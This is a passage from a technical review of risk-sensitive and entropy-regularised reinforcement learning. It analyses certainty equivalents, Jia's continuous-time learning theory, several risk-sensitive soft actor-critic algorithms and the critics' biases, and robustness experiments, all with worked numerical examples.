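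Just below the limit ησ² = 1, the agent cancels almost the entire state and acts with almost no randomness, even at a high temperature. The imagined opponent incurs a penalty of g²/(2ησ²) for shifting the noise by g, while the damage from the shift grows like g²/2. At ησ² = 1 the penalty grows no faster than the damage, so it no longer limits the shift.

With several steps, Σ⁻¹ − ηΠ_{t+1} must be positive definite at every step. This is stricter than the single-step condition because a disturbance can also cause costs at later steps. Suppose the agent repeats the scalar problem, with a cost of (u² + x′²)/2 at each step. At ησ² = 0.6, the certainty equivalent is finite for one step but infinite for two. As the planning horizon grows, the upper limit on ησ² falls toward 0.5, half its single-step value.

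### Exploration with a preset variance

Lleo and Runggaldier study a similar linear system, with investment problems in mind, but they fix the variance Ξ of the exploration noise in advance, so the agent chooses only the mean ū. Their problem is a randomised version of the linear exponential quadratic Gaussian problem from control theory.

In the risk-neutral game that they derive from the duality between free energy and relative entropy, the agent's task for the scalar step is to choose ū to minimise

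(η/2)[(ū + e)² + (x + ū + e + g)²] − g²/(2σ²) − e²/(2Ξ)

while the opponent shifts the mean of the system noise by g and the mean of the exploration noise by e to maximise it. Lleo and Runggaldier trace the penalty on g to the replacement of the risk-sensitive criterion with a risk-neutral one, and the penalty on e to the randomised control.

Solving the game gives ū = −x/(2 − ησ²), the same mean as in Ito and Kashima's formula. The opponent pushes the state away from zero by g = ησ²x/(2 − ησ²), which is x/3 at ησ² = 0.5, but does not shift the exploration noise, so e = 0. The shift e affects the costs only through the sum ū + e, and the agent has already chosen ū so that a small change in this sum makes no difference. This weakens Ito and Kashima's claim that the duality justifies entropy regularisation, because the exploration part of the penalty is zero at the solution and does not affect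 how much the agent explores.

The agreement on the mean also depends on where the backward recursion starts. By Lleo and Runggaldier's definition of the final value, it should start at 2θM_T, where θ is their name for η and M_T is the weight on the squared final state. Their main theorem gives M_T instead, and their numerical example uses that value. The example has θ = 1, M_T = 4 and a noise variance of 0.15, so the recursion should start at 8. This is above the limit of 1/0.15, or about 6.7, so the criterion is infinite for every control. The example doesn't reveal this because it starts at 4, which is below the limit.

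The game also gives too low a certainty equivalent, because the true worst case widens the noise as well as shifting it. At η = 0.5 and σ² = 1, with no exploration, the constant part of the certainty equivalent, which doesn't affect the control, is 0.69, but the game gives 0.50.

Nothing in this solution corresponds to Ito and Kashima's variance formula, since Ξ is an input. There is only an upper bound, because exploration noise adds to a risk that the criterion already penalises. For the scalar step, the bound is

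Ξ < (1 − ησ²)/(η(2 − ησ²))

or 2/3 at η = 0.5 and σ² = 1. (The simplified scalar condition in the paper has a sign error and would allow any Ξ below 1 in this case.) The bound equals the variance of the Gibbs policy at τ = 1/η. An agent that explores with the Gibbs variance therefore stays within it only if ητ is below 1, the same condition as for the Rényi objective. The log-probability objective needs no such limit for a risk-averse agent, because its bonus compensates for each unlucky draw.

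### Jia's continuous-time theory

In continuous time, the noise that reaches the agent between one moment and the next is Gaussian even when the system isn't linear. Jia uses this to build a theory of risk-sensitive learning, first posted in 2024 and revised in March 2026. The state follows

dX = b(X,a)dt + σ(X,a)dW

where the agent doesn't know b or σ. The agent maximises rewards, so the risk parameter is β again, and the objective is

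J = (1/β) log E[exp(β(∫(r − τ log π)dt + final reward))]

The entropy term is inside the exponential because Jia treats it as a fictitious reward for acting randomly. The temperature τ is now the reward per nat of entropy per unit of time.

An ordinary Q-value is of no use here. If the agent holds an action for only an instant, the action hardly affects the return, so all actions have nearly the same Q-value. Jia works with the rate at which an action adds to the value J, written q. With one state variable and subscripts for derivatives,

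q(a) = J_t + b(a)J_x + ½σ(a)²J_xx + r(a) + (β/2)σ(a)²J_x²

and the optimal policy is the Gibbs policy, π(a) = exp(q(a)/τ). Only the last term of q contains β explicitly. If the agent's actions don't affect the size of the noise, this term is the same for every action, and β changes the policy only through J. If they do, as when an investor buys more of a risky stock, β also changes the comparison between actions directly.

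To learn J and q from data, Jia uses a martingale, a random process whose expected future value always equals its present value. At every moment, the exponential of β times the reward so far plus the value still to come is a forecast of the exponential of the final total. A correct forecast has no predictable drift. Over a short time Δt, this implies

E[ΔJ + rΔt − qΔt + (β/2)(ΔJ)²] = 0

where ΔJ is the change in value. The squared term comes from expanding the exponential. It matters because noise changes J by an amount proportional to √Δt, so the square is as large as the other terms, while cubes and higher powers are negligible. The sum of (ΔJ)² along a path is the quadratic variation of the value. For a negative β, the condition penalises values that fluctuate a lot on the way.

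A risk-neutral learning algorithm can therefore be made risk-sensitive by adding one term to its prediction error, without computing an exponential of the return. The condition also holds for data collected under other policies. Policy gradients, which improve a policy's parameters directly, need a further term that involves both J and its gradient and that the agent can't compute directly from the data. Jia gives an example in which a system returns to zero at a rate φ and the reward is its final position. When the starting position, duration and φ are all 1 and β = −1, the true gradient with respect to φ is −0.22, but leaving out the policy-gradient term gives −0.37.

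### Does the placement of entropy still matter?

In discrete time, a risk-averse agent's policy can depend on whether the entropy term compensates for each action draw or rewards randomness on average. This difference disappears when the agent redraws its action continuously. Jia's equation for the value of a given policy averages the log-probability over actions, with no penalty for the risk of the draw.

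A randomly drawn action held for a time Δt changes the return by an amount proportional to Δt, so it contributes variance proportional to Δt². There are 1/Δt draws per unit of time, so their total variance is proportional to Δt and vanishes as Δt goes to zero. The noise in the state has variance proportional to Δt at each step, so its total variance doesn't vanish.

For example, if the cost is quadratic and the agent is limited to Gaussian policies, the action variance under the Shannon objective is the Gibbs variance divided by 1 + ητΔt, where Δt is how long the agent holds each action. With η = τ = 1, this halves the variance when Δt = 1 but lowers it by only about 1% when Δt = 0.01. A real controller can't redraw its action continuously, so a small difference from the Gibbs variance remains.

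Moving the entropy term completely out of the exponential can still change the policy, because β then no longer applies to differences in entropy between the states the agent might visit.

### Learning to invest

Jia applies the theory to Merton's investment problem, where an investor divides wealth between a stock and a bond. The stock has average growth rate μ and volatility σ, and the bond pays interest rate r. The investor's utility from final wealth x is the power function x^β/β. Since x^β equals exp(β log x), this is exponential utility of log wealth.

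If a fraction a of the wealth is in the stock, the rate of growth of log wealth, adjusted for risk, is

r + (μ − r)a − ½(1 − β)σ²a²

This is a parabola in a, so the optimal policy is again a Gaussian, with

mean (μ − r)/((1 − β)σ²) and variance τ/((1 − β)σ²)

As in the linear system, β affects both the mean and the variance of the policy, while τ affects only the variance. In Jia's simulations, the stock's expected return μ is 10%, the risk-free rate r is 2%, the volatility σ is 30% and β is −1, which gives an average stock share of 44%. With β = 0, the average would be 89%.

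Random trading lowers the investor's risk-adjusted growth rate by τ/2, whatever the values of μ, σ and β. At τ = 1, a year of it is as bad as losing 39% of the initial wealth. The benefit of randomness is that the investor, who doesn't know μ or σ, can learn from it. On average, each episode of length 1 closes a fraction

step size × τ × (1 − β)σ²

of the gap between the learned mean and the correct one. With a step size of 0.1, this is 1.8% at τ = 1 and 0.5% at τ = 0.3. At τ = 0 the investor learns nothing, because every observation comes from the same stock share. Jia calls the product of temperature and step size an "effective learning rate".

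The convergence theorem holds τ fixed and lets the step size shrink as 1/n, where n is the number of episodes. The mean squared error of the learned policy then also falls as 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors. A second theorem bounds the investor's total loss over N episodes, and the bound depends on how the investor trades while learning:

| Policy used to measure the loss | Temperature | Step size | Total loss grows at most as |
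|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mean, without randomness | constant | 1/n | (log N)⁴ |
| Random policy | 1/√n | 1/√n | √N, apart from logarithms |

The effective learning rate falls as 1/n in both rows. In the second row, the penalty of τ/2 per episode alone adds up to about √N. The first row suits an investor who can experiment in a simulator and measure only how well the learned mean would perform.

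The best temperature differs in the same way in the simulations, which compared initial temperatures of 3, 1 and 0.3 over 100,000 episodes. When Jia measured the loss of the learned mean, the lowest initial temperature did worse in the long run because the investor learned too slowly. When the investor traded with the random policy itself, a lower initial temperature reduced the loss.

### Risk aversion as a correction for limited data

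In another experiment, the true goal is risk-neutral, and risk aversion is used only to make learning from a small dataset more reliable. The system is linear with a quadratic reward, but both the state and the action affect the size of the noise. The agent can't interact with the system and has only a recording of length 1, 10 or 100, made under a policy that ignores the state. Jia tried eight values of β from 0 to −20, repeated each simulation 10,000 times and compared the learned policies with the optimal one.

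The table shows the β that gave the smallest mean squared error in the policy's slope, which determines how strongly the action responds to the state. The numbers in brackets are the errors at β = 0 and at the best β.

| | Length 1 | Length 10 | Length 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 3 | −10 (2.37, 0.89) | −1 (0.308, 0.106) | −2 (0.0186, 0.0116) |
| τ = 1 | −2 (0.92, 0.80) | −0.5 (0.038, 0.036) | −1 (0.0042, 0.0038) |
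| τ = 0.3 | −2 (0.2989, 0.2987) | −5 (0.207, 0.204) | −1 (0.0031, 0.0029) |

Jia concludes that the best β moves towards zero as data accumulate, as one would expect if risk aversion guards against the difference between a small sample and the real system. The trend is only rough. The best β is closer to zero at length 100 than at length 1 for every temperature, but between lengths 10 and 100 it moves away from zero in two of the three rows. The results at length 1 are also weak evidence about useful policies. The correct slope is about −0.60, so an agent that ignored the data and guessed zero would have an error of 0.36, less than half the best error at τ = 3 or τ = 1.

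Too much risk aversion does more harm when data are plentiful. At τ = 1 and β = −20, the error is 2.3 with the shortest recording and 10.8 with the longest.

The choice of temperature τ mattered more than the choice of β in most of these cases, even though τ did not affect which data the agent received. With the longest recording, lowering τ from 3 to 1 at β = 0 cut the error by 77%, while choosing the best β at τ = 3 cut it by 38%.

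## Soft actor-critic algorithms with a risk parameter

Jia's learning rule needs only one extra term because noise over a very short time is Gaussian. Algorithms that act in discrete steps can't use this simplification. Several of them add a risk parameter to soft actor-critic, but they differ in which risk their critics measure.

Soft actor-critic learns from a buffer of past transitions, each made up of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. It trains a critic network, which estimates Q(s,a), to minimise the squared distance to the target

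y = r + γ Σ_a′ π(a′|s′) [Q(s′,a′) − τ log π(a′|s′)]

where the Q on the right comes from a slowly updated copy of the critic. A second network, the actor, minimises Σₐ π(a|s) [τ log π(a|s) − Q(s,a)], and the Gibbs policy with a uniform reference attains the minimum. The designer either fixes the action temperature τ or lets the algorithm adjust it to keep the policy's entropy near a chosen level.

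### Why one sampled transition isn't enough

A critic trained with squared error settles on the average of its targets. For a risk-neutral critic, one sampled next state per transition is therefore enough, because the average over many transitions is the expectation that the Bellman equation asks for. With a risk parameter, the next states should contribute

(1/β) log E[exp(βV(s′))]

where the expectation is inside the logarithm. If a single sample replaces the expectation, the logarithm and the exponential cancel and leave V(s′). Averaging these targets gives E[V(s′)], the risk-neutral value, whatever β is.

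Suppose the next state is worth 2 or 0 with equal probability and β = −1. The certainty equivalent is 0.57, but the one-sample targets average 1.00. With two sampled next states per target, the average is 0.78, and with ten it is 0.60. *Beyond Expectation* describes the same bias in estimates from m sampled returns, where it shrinks as 1/m and is optimistic when β is negative. Drawing ten next states from the same state and action requires a simulator or learned model, because a buffer of real experience usually contains only one.

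### Learning the exponential

Enders and colleagues first remove the logarithm by training the critic on W(s,a) = exp(βQ(s,a)). The Bellman equation becomes

W(s,a) = E[ exp(βr + βγτH(s′)) Σ_a′ π(a′|s′) W(s′,a′)^γ ]

where H(s′) is the entropy of the policy in s′. The expectation is now on the outside, so a single sampled next state gives a target that is right on average. The actor recovers the Q-values from (1/β) log W.

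This version mostly failed. The agent had to collect items on a grid and deliver them. It learned a reasonable policy at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.01 and at negative values of β it learned to stand still and earn nothing. Enders and colleagues suspect that learning the exponential causes the instability, and a short calculation supports this. An error of ε in W changes the recovered Q by about ε/(|β|W). For a true Q of 10 and an error of 0.01, Q changes by about 0.04 at β = 0.1 but by 0.9 at β = 0.01, where all the values of W are close to 1. At β = −1 the correct W is 0.000045, and the same error makes the recovered Q 4.6 instead of 10.

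### What the one-sample critic measures

Enders and colleagues therefore go back to learning Q, with the target

y = (1/β) log Σ_a′ π(a′|s′) exp(β[r + γ(Q(s′,a′) + τH(s′))])

This target sums over all the next actions but uses only the one next state in the buffer. The reward and the entropy are the same for every a′, so they come out of the logarithm:

y = r + γτH(s′) + (1/β) log Σ_a′ π(a′|s′) exp(βγQ(s′,a′))

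The squared loss makes the critic settle on the average of y over next states, which is

Q(s,a) = E[r] + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) [ τH(s′) + (1/(βγ)) log Σ_a′ π(a′|s′) exp(βγQ(s′,a′)) ]

The log of an average exponential now applies only to the next action, and a plain average applies to the next states. The trained critic is therefore risk-averse toward the randomness of the agent's own actions and risk-neutral toward randomness in the environment, including noise in the reward.

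When β = −1, γ is near 1 and there is no entropy bonus, this critic assigns a value of 1.00 to an equal chance of reaching a state worth 2 or a state worth 0. It assigns 0.57 if the agent always reaches the same state and then draws one of two actions, worth 2 and 0, with equal probability. The two-step backup does the opposite, applying β to transitions but not to the action draw.

Enders and colleagues acknowledge that replacing the expectation with a sample mean gives a biased estimate, but say the algorithm performs well anyway. They don't mention that with one sample the bias removes the whole effect of β on next states, which leaves the risk from the environment out of the critic. Their appendices don't restore this effect. One appendix rearranges the target to keep the exponentials small, and the pseudocode uses the same loss. Another drops the variance term to justify the approximation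 behind their policy-improvement proof, so the proof doesn't account for the risk from the agent's actions.

The remaining effect of β also fades during training. Enders and colleagues set τ to zero after 800,000 of the 2 million steps, and the actor then moves towards always taking the action with the highest Q-value. For a policy that always takes one action a*, the target reduces to r + γQ(s′,a*), which contains neither β nor τ. The improved robustness they report must come from something other than aversion to the environment's randomness, such as aversion to the agent's own random actions early in training.

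The algorithm divides rewards by the standard deviation of the rewards in the buffer, so β and τ apply to normalised rewards, and their equivalent values in the original units change with the buffer. It also replaces the squared loss with the Huber loss, which grows only linearly once an error exceeds 2. For example, if a transition has a 1% chance of losing 10 normalised units and otherwise yields 0, the certainty equivalent at β = −1 is −5.40. A critic with one-sample targets learns −0.10 under the squared loss and only −0.02 under the Huber loss, which gives less weight to the rare large error.

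### Transforming both sides

Ito and Kashima keep a critic that estimates Q but compare exponentials in its loss. In their cost notation, with η = −β, the critic should satisfy the relation

Q(s,a) − c(s,a) = (1/η) log E[exp(ηV(s′))]

They define T(v) = (exp(ηv) − 1)/η. Multiplying the relation by η, taking exponentials, subtracting 1 and dividing by η gives

T(Q(s,a) − c(s,a)) = E[T(V(s′))]

The loss is half the squared difference between the two sides, and its gradient is

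∇Q · exp(η(Q − c)) · { T(Q − c) − E[T(V(s′))] }

The expectation over next states appears only once and outside any nonlinear function, so replacing it with one sampled next state leaves the gradient unbiased. A second network learns V in the same way from the average of T(Q + log π) over the agent's actions, and the actor minimises the same average. As η goes to zero, T(v) approaches v and all three losses become those of ordinary soft actor-critic.

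Subtracting 1 and dividing by η keeps values from crowding together when η is near 0. At η = 0.01, T(10) is 10.5 and T(11) is 11.6, whereas the plain exponentials are 1.11 and 1.12. This rescaling doesn't help when ηQ is large, because the exponential appears both in front of the bracket and inside it, and the gradient can grow like exp(2ηQ). In the experiment on Pendulum-v1, a standard pendulum swing-up task, learning failed when |η| was above 0.03.

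Even with a limit of 0.03, the agent can be far from risk-neutral. If the total cost is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 100, η = 0.03 adds a risk penalty of 150. Ito and Kashima point out that the limit depends on the size of the costs. For example, a remaining cost of 500 would give exp(0.03 × 500), or about 3 million. They regard the problem as common to all reinforcement learning with exponential utility.

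Even without numerical overflow, the average of exp(βV(s′)) can be hard to estimate from samples. If V(s′) is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the variance of exp(βV(s′)) divided by its squared mean is exp(β²σ²) − 1. Estimating the average to within 10% then takes about 170 samples when |β|σ = 1, about 5,400 when it is 2, and about 810,000 when it is 3. A few extreme samples dominate the average, so an unbiased gradient can be useless if the replay buffer lacks them.

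### Keeping the exponent in the network

*Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) also trains on exponentials, but its network outputs the exponent, an estimate of βQ. Let x be this output for the current state and action, and y the target, βr plus γ times the output for the next state and action. The loss is (eˣ − eʸ)², and its gradient is proportional to

eˣ(eˣ − eʸ) = exp(x + max(x,y)) · f(x,y)

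where f always lies between −1 and 1. Only the first factor can explode or vanish. The algorithm divides it by its largest value in the current batch of samples when β is positive, and by its smallest when β is negative. It then clips the logarithm of the result to a range from −c to c.

The loss is correctly minimized when eˣ equals the average of eʸ over next states. Dividing by a constant would change only the step size, although the divisor here varies from batch to batch. Clipping has a larger effect because, when β is negative, the transitions with the worst outcomes have the largest weights, and the upper limit reduces those weights.

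In the earlier example, a transition loses 10 with probability 1%, and β = −1. If c = 5 and the harmless outcomes set the smallest weight in each batch, the weight of the loss stays under the limit and the critic learns the correct value, −5.40. With c = 4, it learns −0.80. If clipping gave all samples equal weight, the critic would learn −0.01, a smaller loss than the average of 0.10. In the example with next states worth 2 and 0, equal weights would give the risk-neutral value, 1.00.

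The changes improved stability in the experiments. On CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the new critic learned a good policy at all four tested values of β between −1 and 1, while a network that represented the exponential directly did so at only one. But because CartPole is deterministic, a correct critic should give nearly the same values at every β, so the test doesn't show whether the new critic measures risk.

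A second test adds noise with mean zero and variance 1 to the reward when an inverted pendulum's cart is on one side. At β = −1 the noise is equivalent to a loss of 0.5 per step, while a risk-neutral agent has no reason to avoid it. The trained agent avoided that side at β = −1 and sought it at β = 1, and its returns stayed high in both cases. In three simulated robot tasks with noisier regions, risk-averse versions also learned to avoid those regions. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* notes that the stabilising steps may not be enough in every setting and that β needs tuning for each task.

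### Learning the opponent

Because a certainty equivalent is also an average under tilted probabilities with a relative-entropy correction, an algorithm that learns the tilted probabilities can use an ordinary critic and avoid exponentials altogether. Granados, Ebrahimi and Pacheco (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Variational Actor-Critic*, do this with two models of the environment. The first, p, learns to predict the transitions in the buffer. The second, q, learns to maximise

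E_q[βV(s′)] − KL(q‖p)

Its optimum is the opponent's tilted distribution from the two-step backup. A similar pair of models handles random rewards. The agent then practises in the tilted models, and the critic learns from the reward

r − (1/β) log(q/p)

with one such correction for the transition and one for the reward. The target is linear in the sampled next state, so the critic needs no logarithm of an average. (The printed loss for the tilted transition model has a plus sign before the penalty and no β on the value. Neither agrees with the Bellman operator that the loss approximates, given that the critic works in units of reward.)

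The bias now comes from the models. If q hasn't reached its optimum, a risk-averse agent faces too weak an opponent and overestimates its value. For two equally likely next states worth 2 and 0 at β = −1, the optimal q gives the good state a probability of 12%, and the value is 0.57. If q gives it 30%, the estimate is 0.68, and if q still equals p, the estimate is 1.00. Granados and colleagues use Gaussian models. These can match the optimal q when p is Gaussian and V is linear, because the optimal q is then a shifted Gaussian. They can't match it when the next states fall into two separate groups, such as staying on a ledge and falling off.

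The method's risk measure also excludes the randomness in the agent's actions, because q changes the transitions and rewards but keeps the actual policy for actions. This matches the two-step backup, but Granados and colleagues start from the certainty equivalent of the return over whole trajectories, which includes that randomness. The method's risk measure and this starting objective agree when the policy is deterministic.

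The algorithm was tested on three simulated robot tasks in which one region adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to the reward. Over ten runs per task, the risk-averse agents learned to avoid the noisy region and earned higher returns than three other risk-averse methods. However, the algorithm needs four learned models in addition to the actor and critic.

### A bound that reverses the preference

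*Beyond Expectation* uses the same identity but learns only one model. Its critic estimates U = βV, which should satisfy

U(s) = βr + γ log E_p[exp(U(s′))]

For any distribution q, log E_p[exp U(s′)] is at least E_q[U(s′)] − KL(q‖p), with equality when q is the tilted distribution. The algorithm replaces the logarithm with this lower bound and approximates the KL term with log q(s′|s), evaluated at the observed next state. The resulting target is numerically stable because it contains no exponentials. *Beyond Expectation* proves that, with linear value features and a strong enough penalty on large weights, the expected squared error in the learned weights shrinks as 1/t after t updates.

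That proof concerns the distance to the weights that minimise the algorithm's own loss, and those weights can be far from the correct values. The model q learns to predict observed transitions, so it approaches p and not the tilted distribution. When q = p, the bound is the average of U(s′), with no risk adjustment, and the average of log q is −H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of the next state. *Beyond Expectation* itself derives that the critic then does ordinary risk-neutral learning with the reward βr − γH(p).

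Dividing by β gives the effect in units of reward:

r − (γ/β) H(p)

When β is negative, the second term is a bonus of γ/|β| per nat of unpredictability. A supposedly risk-averse agent therefore favors random transitions, and a risk-seeking one avoids them. For next states worth 2 and 0 with γ near 1, this critic learns 1.69 instead of the correct 0.57 at β = −1, and 0.31 instead of 1.43 at β = 1. The bonus also grows as β approaches zero, where risk should matter least. *Beyond Expectation* bounds the bias but doesn't discuss its sign after the division by β.

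The experiments are hard to reconcile with either account alone. In CliffWalking, where an agent must walk along a cliff to reach a goal, the agent with β = −0.01 stayed furthest from the edge and took 17.0 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6. The agent with β = 0.01 took exactly 15 steps every time. The longer route could reflect risk aversion, but it could also come from a reward for policy entropy. The transitions are deterministic and q predicts the next state without using the action, so the entropy of the next state comes entirely from the policy, and a negative β rewards it. Massiani and colleagues found that such a reward also moves paths away from a cliff. At β = −0.01, however, the full bonus would be about 100 per nat, enough to make wandering more attractive than reaching the goal. Since the agent did reach the goal, the trained critic can't have included anything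 close to the full bonus, and the experiment doesn't settle which effect kept the agent away from the edge.

### Learning the whole distribution

Distributional methods train a critic to learn the distribution of the random return G(s,a), then apply a risk measure to that distribution. One sampled next state per transition is enough, because the return distribution is a mixture of the distributions that follow from each next state. Enders and colleagues note that this works with any risk measure but makes the algorithm more complex. Ma, Xia and colleagues applied the approach to soft actor-critic in 2020 under the name DSAC.

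If the critic learns soft returns, its target for one transition is a sample of

r + γ[G(s′,a′) − τ log π(a′|s′)]

The learned distribution then includes the entropy bonuses, so the risk measure applies to them too. As under the log-probability objective, the bonus offsets the lower value of a worse action when the agent happens to draw one. For actions worth 1 and 0 with τ = 1, the Gibbs policy's average over the worst 10% of cases is therefore 1.31, the same as the soft value. If the critic learned only the rewards, that average would be 0, because the agent draws the worse action 27% of the time.

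Applying the same risk measure to G(s,a) in every state gives neither the static nor the nested criterion. The agent treats each state as a new starting point, with its original level of risk aversion, while the learned distribution depends on how the current policy will act later.

The accuracy of the tail depends on how the critic represents the distribution. If the critic uses 32 evenly spaced quantiles, the lowest is at about 1.6%, so a loss of 10 that occurs 1% of the time doesn't affect any of them. A certainty equivalent computed from those quantiles would be 0 instead of −5.40.

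DSAC was still a strong baseline in 2026. *Beyond Expectation* compared it with the relaxed critic on a portfolio of US stocks over a 2021–2023 test period. A version of DSAC that used conditional value at risk gained 47%, with a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its standard deviation) of 0.66. The relaxed critic at β = −0.01, the value chosen on earlier data, gained 22%, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.06.

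### What happens to the action temperature

In most of these algorithms, a designer can't set τ and β independently throughout training. The table lists each algorithm's temperature and the value its critic learns at β = −1 when the possible next states are worth 2 and 0, if the networks can fit their targets and γ is near 1.

| Algorithm | Learned value (correct: 0.57) | Action temperature |
|---|---|---|
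| Enders and colleagues | 1.00 | separate, but zero after 800,000 steps |
| Ito and Kashima | 0.57 | fixed at 1 |
| *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* | 0.57, or up to 1.00 with clipping | none |
| Granados and colleagues | 0.57 with the best tilted model | fixed at 1, in the actor only |
| *Beyond Expectation* | 1.69 | none |
| DSAC with a certainty equivalent | 0.57 | separate |

In Ito and Kashima's losses, a designer can still change the temperature by rescaling the costs and η together. This leaves the exponent ηQ unchanged, so raising the temperature does not create or fix the numerical problem.

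Granados and colleagues add the entropy term to the actor's loss but leave it out of the critic's target. The actor still moves towards a Gibbs policy, but the Q-values contain no bonus for entropy at later steps. With actions worth 1 and 0, the critic values the state at 0.73, the average reward under that policy, whereas the soft value would be 1.31. The agent therefore acts randomly but doesn't favour states for offering many good actions. They also tested a version without any entropy term, using TD3, an algorithm with a deterministic actor.

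*Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* also builds on TD3 and explores by adding Gaussian noise of a preset size to the chosen action. TD3 adds a small amount of clipped noise to the next action in the critic's target as well. This second noise is inside the exponential, so the risk penalty set by β applies to it as well as to randomness in the environment, and no entropy bonus offsets that penalty.

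## Varying and choosing the two values

Most risk-sensitive versions of soft actor-critic fix the action temperature τ or drop it, which loses little if the risk parameter β can have the same effect. In theory, the two parameters have different effects. With a uniform reference, raising τ never reverses a preference in a single decision, and β has no effect in the two-step backup when transitions are deterministic. But both are reputed to make policies robust, meaning that the policies keep working when the environment differs from the one in training, so a designer who wants only robustness might need only one of them.

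### Deliveries under a shifted distribution

Enders and colleagues tested this on a grid of 5×5 cells. Items appear in random cells and disappear after ten steps. The agent has 200 steps to carry items, one at a time, to a fixed target. It earns 15 per delivery and loses 1 per move. They trained agents on one distribution of item locations and tested them on twelve, including the original.

Each agent's score was its improvement over a greedy rule, which always heads for the most profitable item within reach. For a shifted distribution, the score was this improvement divided by that of an ordinary soft actor-critic agent trained on the shifted distribution. If the soft actor-critic agent beats the greedy rule by 5% and the tested agent beats it by 1%, the tested agent has 20% of the achievable gain.

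| Agent | Share of the achievable gain under shifted distributions |
|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, no entropy term late in training | 20% |
| Risk-averse, no entropy term late in training | up to 53%, at β = −2 |
| Risk-neutral, entropy term kept to the end | up to 60% |
| Risk-neutral, at least 40% of training items moved to random cells | about 60–80% |

Under shifted distributions, risk aversion scored 53% and entropy scored 60%. The order reverses on the training distribution, where moderate risk aversion raised performance and keeping the entropy term lowered it. In a weighted average of the training and shifted scores, risk aversion scores higher once the training distribution has at least 37% of the weight. That break-even point implies that risk aversion leads by about 12 percentage points on the training distribution.

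The lead implies that the ordinary agent didn't find its best policy, because no policy can earn more on average than the best risk-neutral one, apart from the effect of discounting. Enders and colleagues suggest that penalising variance helps training converge. Better convergence may also explain some of the gain under shifted distributions, especially as their critic leaves out risk from the environment.

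No tested combination of the two parameters beat the best result for risk aversion alone or entropy alone, and some runs with τ at 0.15 or 0.2 ended well below the greedy rule. This suggests that the two remedies overlap on this task. However, Enders and colleagues trained each agent with only three random seeds and reported the one that did best in validation, so the evidence is thin and a difference of seven points could be luck.

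### A longer pendulum

Ito and Kashima trained agents to swing up a pendulum of length 1.0, then tested them without retraining at lengths of 1.25 and 1.5. They kept the temperature at 0.1 and compared η = −0.02, −0.01, 0.01 and 0.02 with ordinary soft actor-critic. The agents performed about equally well in training. On the longer pendulums, costs rose less for agents with a larger η. At length 1.5, the cost distribution for ordinary soft actor-critic had a second peak at high costs, while the distribution for η = 0.02 barely changed.

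These results are hard to attribute to risk aversion. The pendulum's dynamics are deterministic, so by Ito and Kashima's own theorem the optimal policy is the same at every η. The risk measure also doesn't cover a change in the pendulum's length, since the imagined opponent can't use transitions that have zero probability in training.

The differences must therefore come from imperfect training. The exponential in the loss changes which errors the networks correct first, and this could favour robust policies. The differences could also be due to chance. Ito and Kashima selected one policy for each η. Their error bars cover 20 repeated trials of that policy, so they don't show how much policies vary between training runs.

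### What the theory of policy entropy guarantees

Much of policy entropy's reputation comes from a theorem in Eysenbach and Levine's *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021). The theorem relates an entropy-regularised objective to the reward an agent can secure when an opponent alters the environment, and its proof shows where this guarantee is weak.

One step in the derivation replaces the logarithm of the total reward over T time steps with log T plus the average of log r, which requires positive rewards. By Jensen's inequality, the replacement is never larger than the original, so the result is a lower bound. The bound can be loose. For example, rewards of 1 and 0.01 add up to 1.01, but the corresponding bound on the total is only 0.2.

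Another step minimises over the opponent's changes. The minimum is the entropy of the action and the next state together, which splits into

H(a|s) + E[H(s′|s,a)]

The first term is the usual policy entropy. The second, which ordinary maximum-entropy methods leave out, rewards the agent for choosing actions with unpredictable results. Omitting it makes no difference if every action's results are equally unpredictable. Otherwise, the second term counteracts a negative β, which penalises unpredictable results when they differ in value.

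An earlier paper, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), considers an agent that must do well under every reward function in some set. It proves that a maximum-entropy agent can solve any such problem if given the reward r(s,a) = log π*(a|s), where π* is a robust policy. With τ = 1, the soft value of every state is then log Σ π* = 0, so the Gibbs policy is π* itself. As the paper acknowledges, finding this reward requires solving the robust problem first.

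Later work supports a limited version of the claim. Ashlag and colleagues proved an exact guarantee against adversarial changes to rewards, but they also constructed problems in which entropy makes the worst outcomes much worse. In the delivery grid, entropy helped when item locations shifted, but setting the temperature too high reduced the gain.

### A target entropy sets the temperature

If a designer does use both parameters, one way to choose them is to set limits in nats and let an algorithm find the penalties that enforce them. For the policy, this is the idea behind the limited capacity K in Grau-Moya and colleagues. Soft actor-critic commonly uses a target entropy H̄ instead and adjusts τ by gradient descent on

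τ · (H(π) − H̄)

The temperature falls when the policy is more random than the target and rises when it is less random.

With this rule, changing β also changes τ, so an experiment that varies β under a fixed target entropy doesn't isolate the effect of β. In the earlier choice between a sure 1 and an even chance of 2.4 or nothing, a target of 0.5 nats corresponds to probabilities of 80% and 20%. At β = 0 the two values differ by 0.20, so τ settles at 0.14. At β = −1 they differ by 0.39, so τ settles at 0.28. Near β = −0.28 the values tie and the policy has an entropy of 0.69 nats at any positive temperature, so the rule drives τ towards zero.

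For continuous actions, the usual target entropy is minus the number of action dimensions. Entropy can be negative here because it depends on the width of the distribution. For example, a uniform distribution of width 0.37 has an entropy of about −1.

### A radius around the model sets the risk parameter

The corresponding limit for β is a radius δ around the transition model P. The opponent may choose any transition probabilities p with KL(p‖P) ≤ δ. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DR-SAC*, build a version of soft actor-critic on this limit. They use the dual form of the worst-case value, which for a negative β reads

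min over p of E_p[V(s′)] = max over β of { (1/β) log E_P[exp(βV(s′))] − δ/|β| }

(The β in their paper is 1/|β| here.) The equation holds because the certainty equivalent is the minimum over p of E_p[V] + KL(p‖P)/|β|. For any p within the radius, it is therefore at most E_p[V] + δ/|β|, so the right-hand side can't exceed the left. The two sides are equal at the β for which the opponent's best shift uses exactly δ nats. If the radius is large enough for the opponent to put all the probability on the worst outcome, the maximum lies at β → −∞. For two equally likely outcomes, this happens once δ reaches log 2, or about 0.69.

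So the agent has a separate β for each state and action, and the size of β depends on how much the next states differ in value. The table compares a fixed radius of 0.1 with a fixed β of −0.47 for two equally likely next states. The last two columns show how far the agent's valuation falls below the mean.

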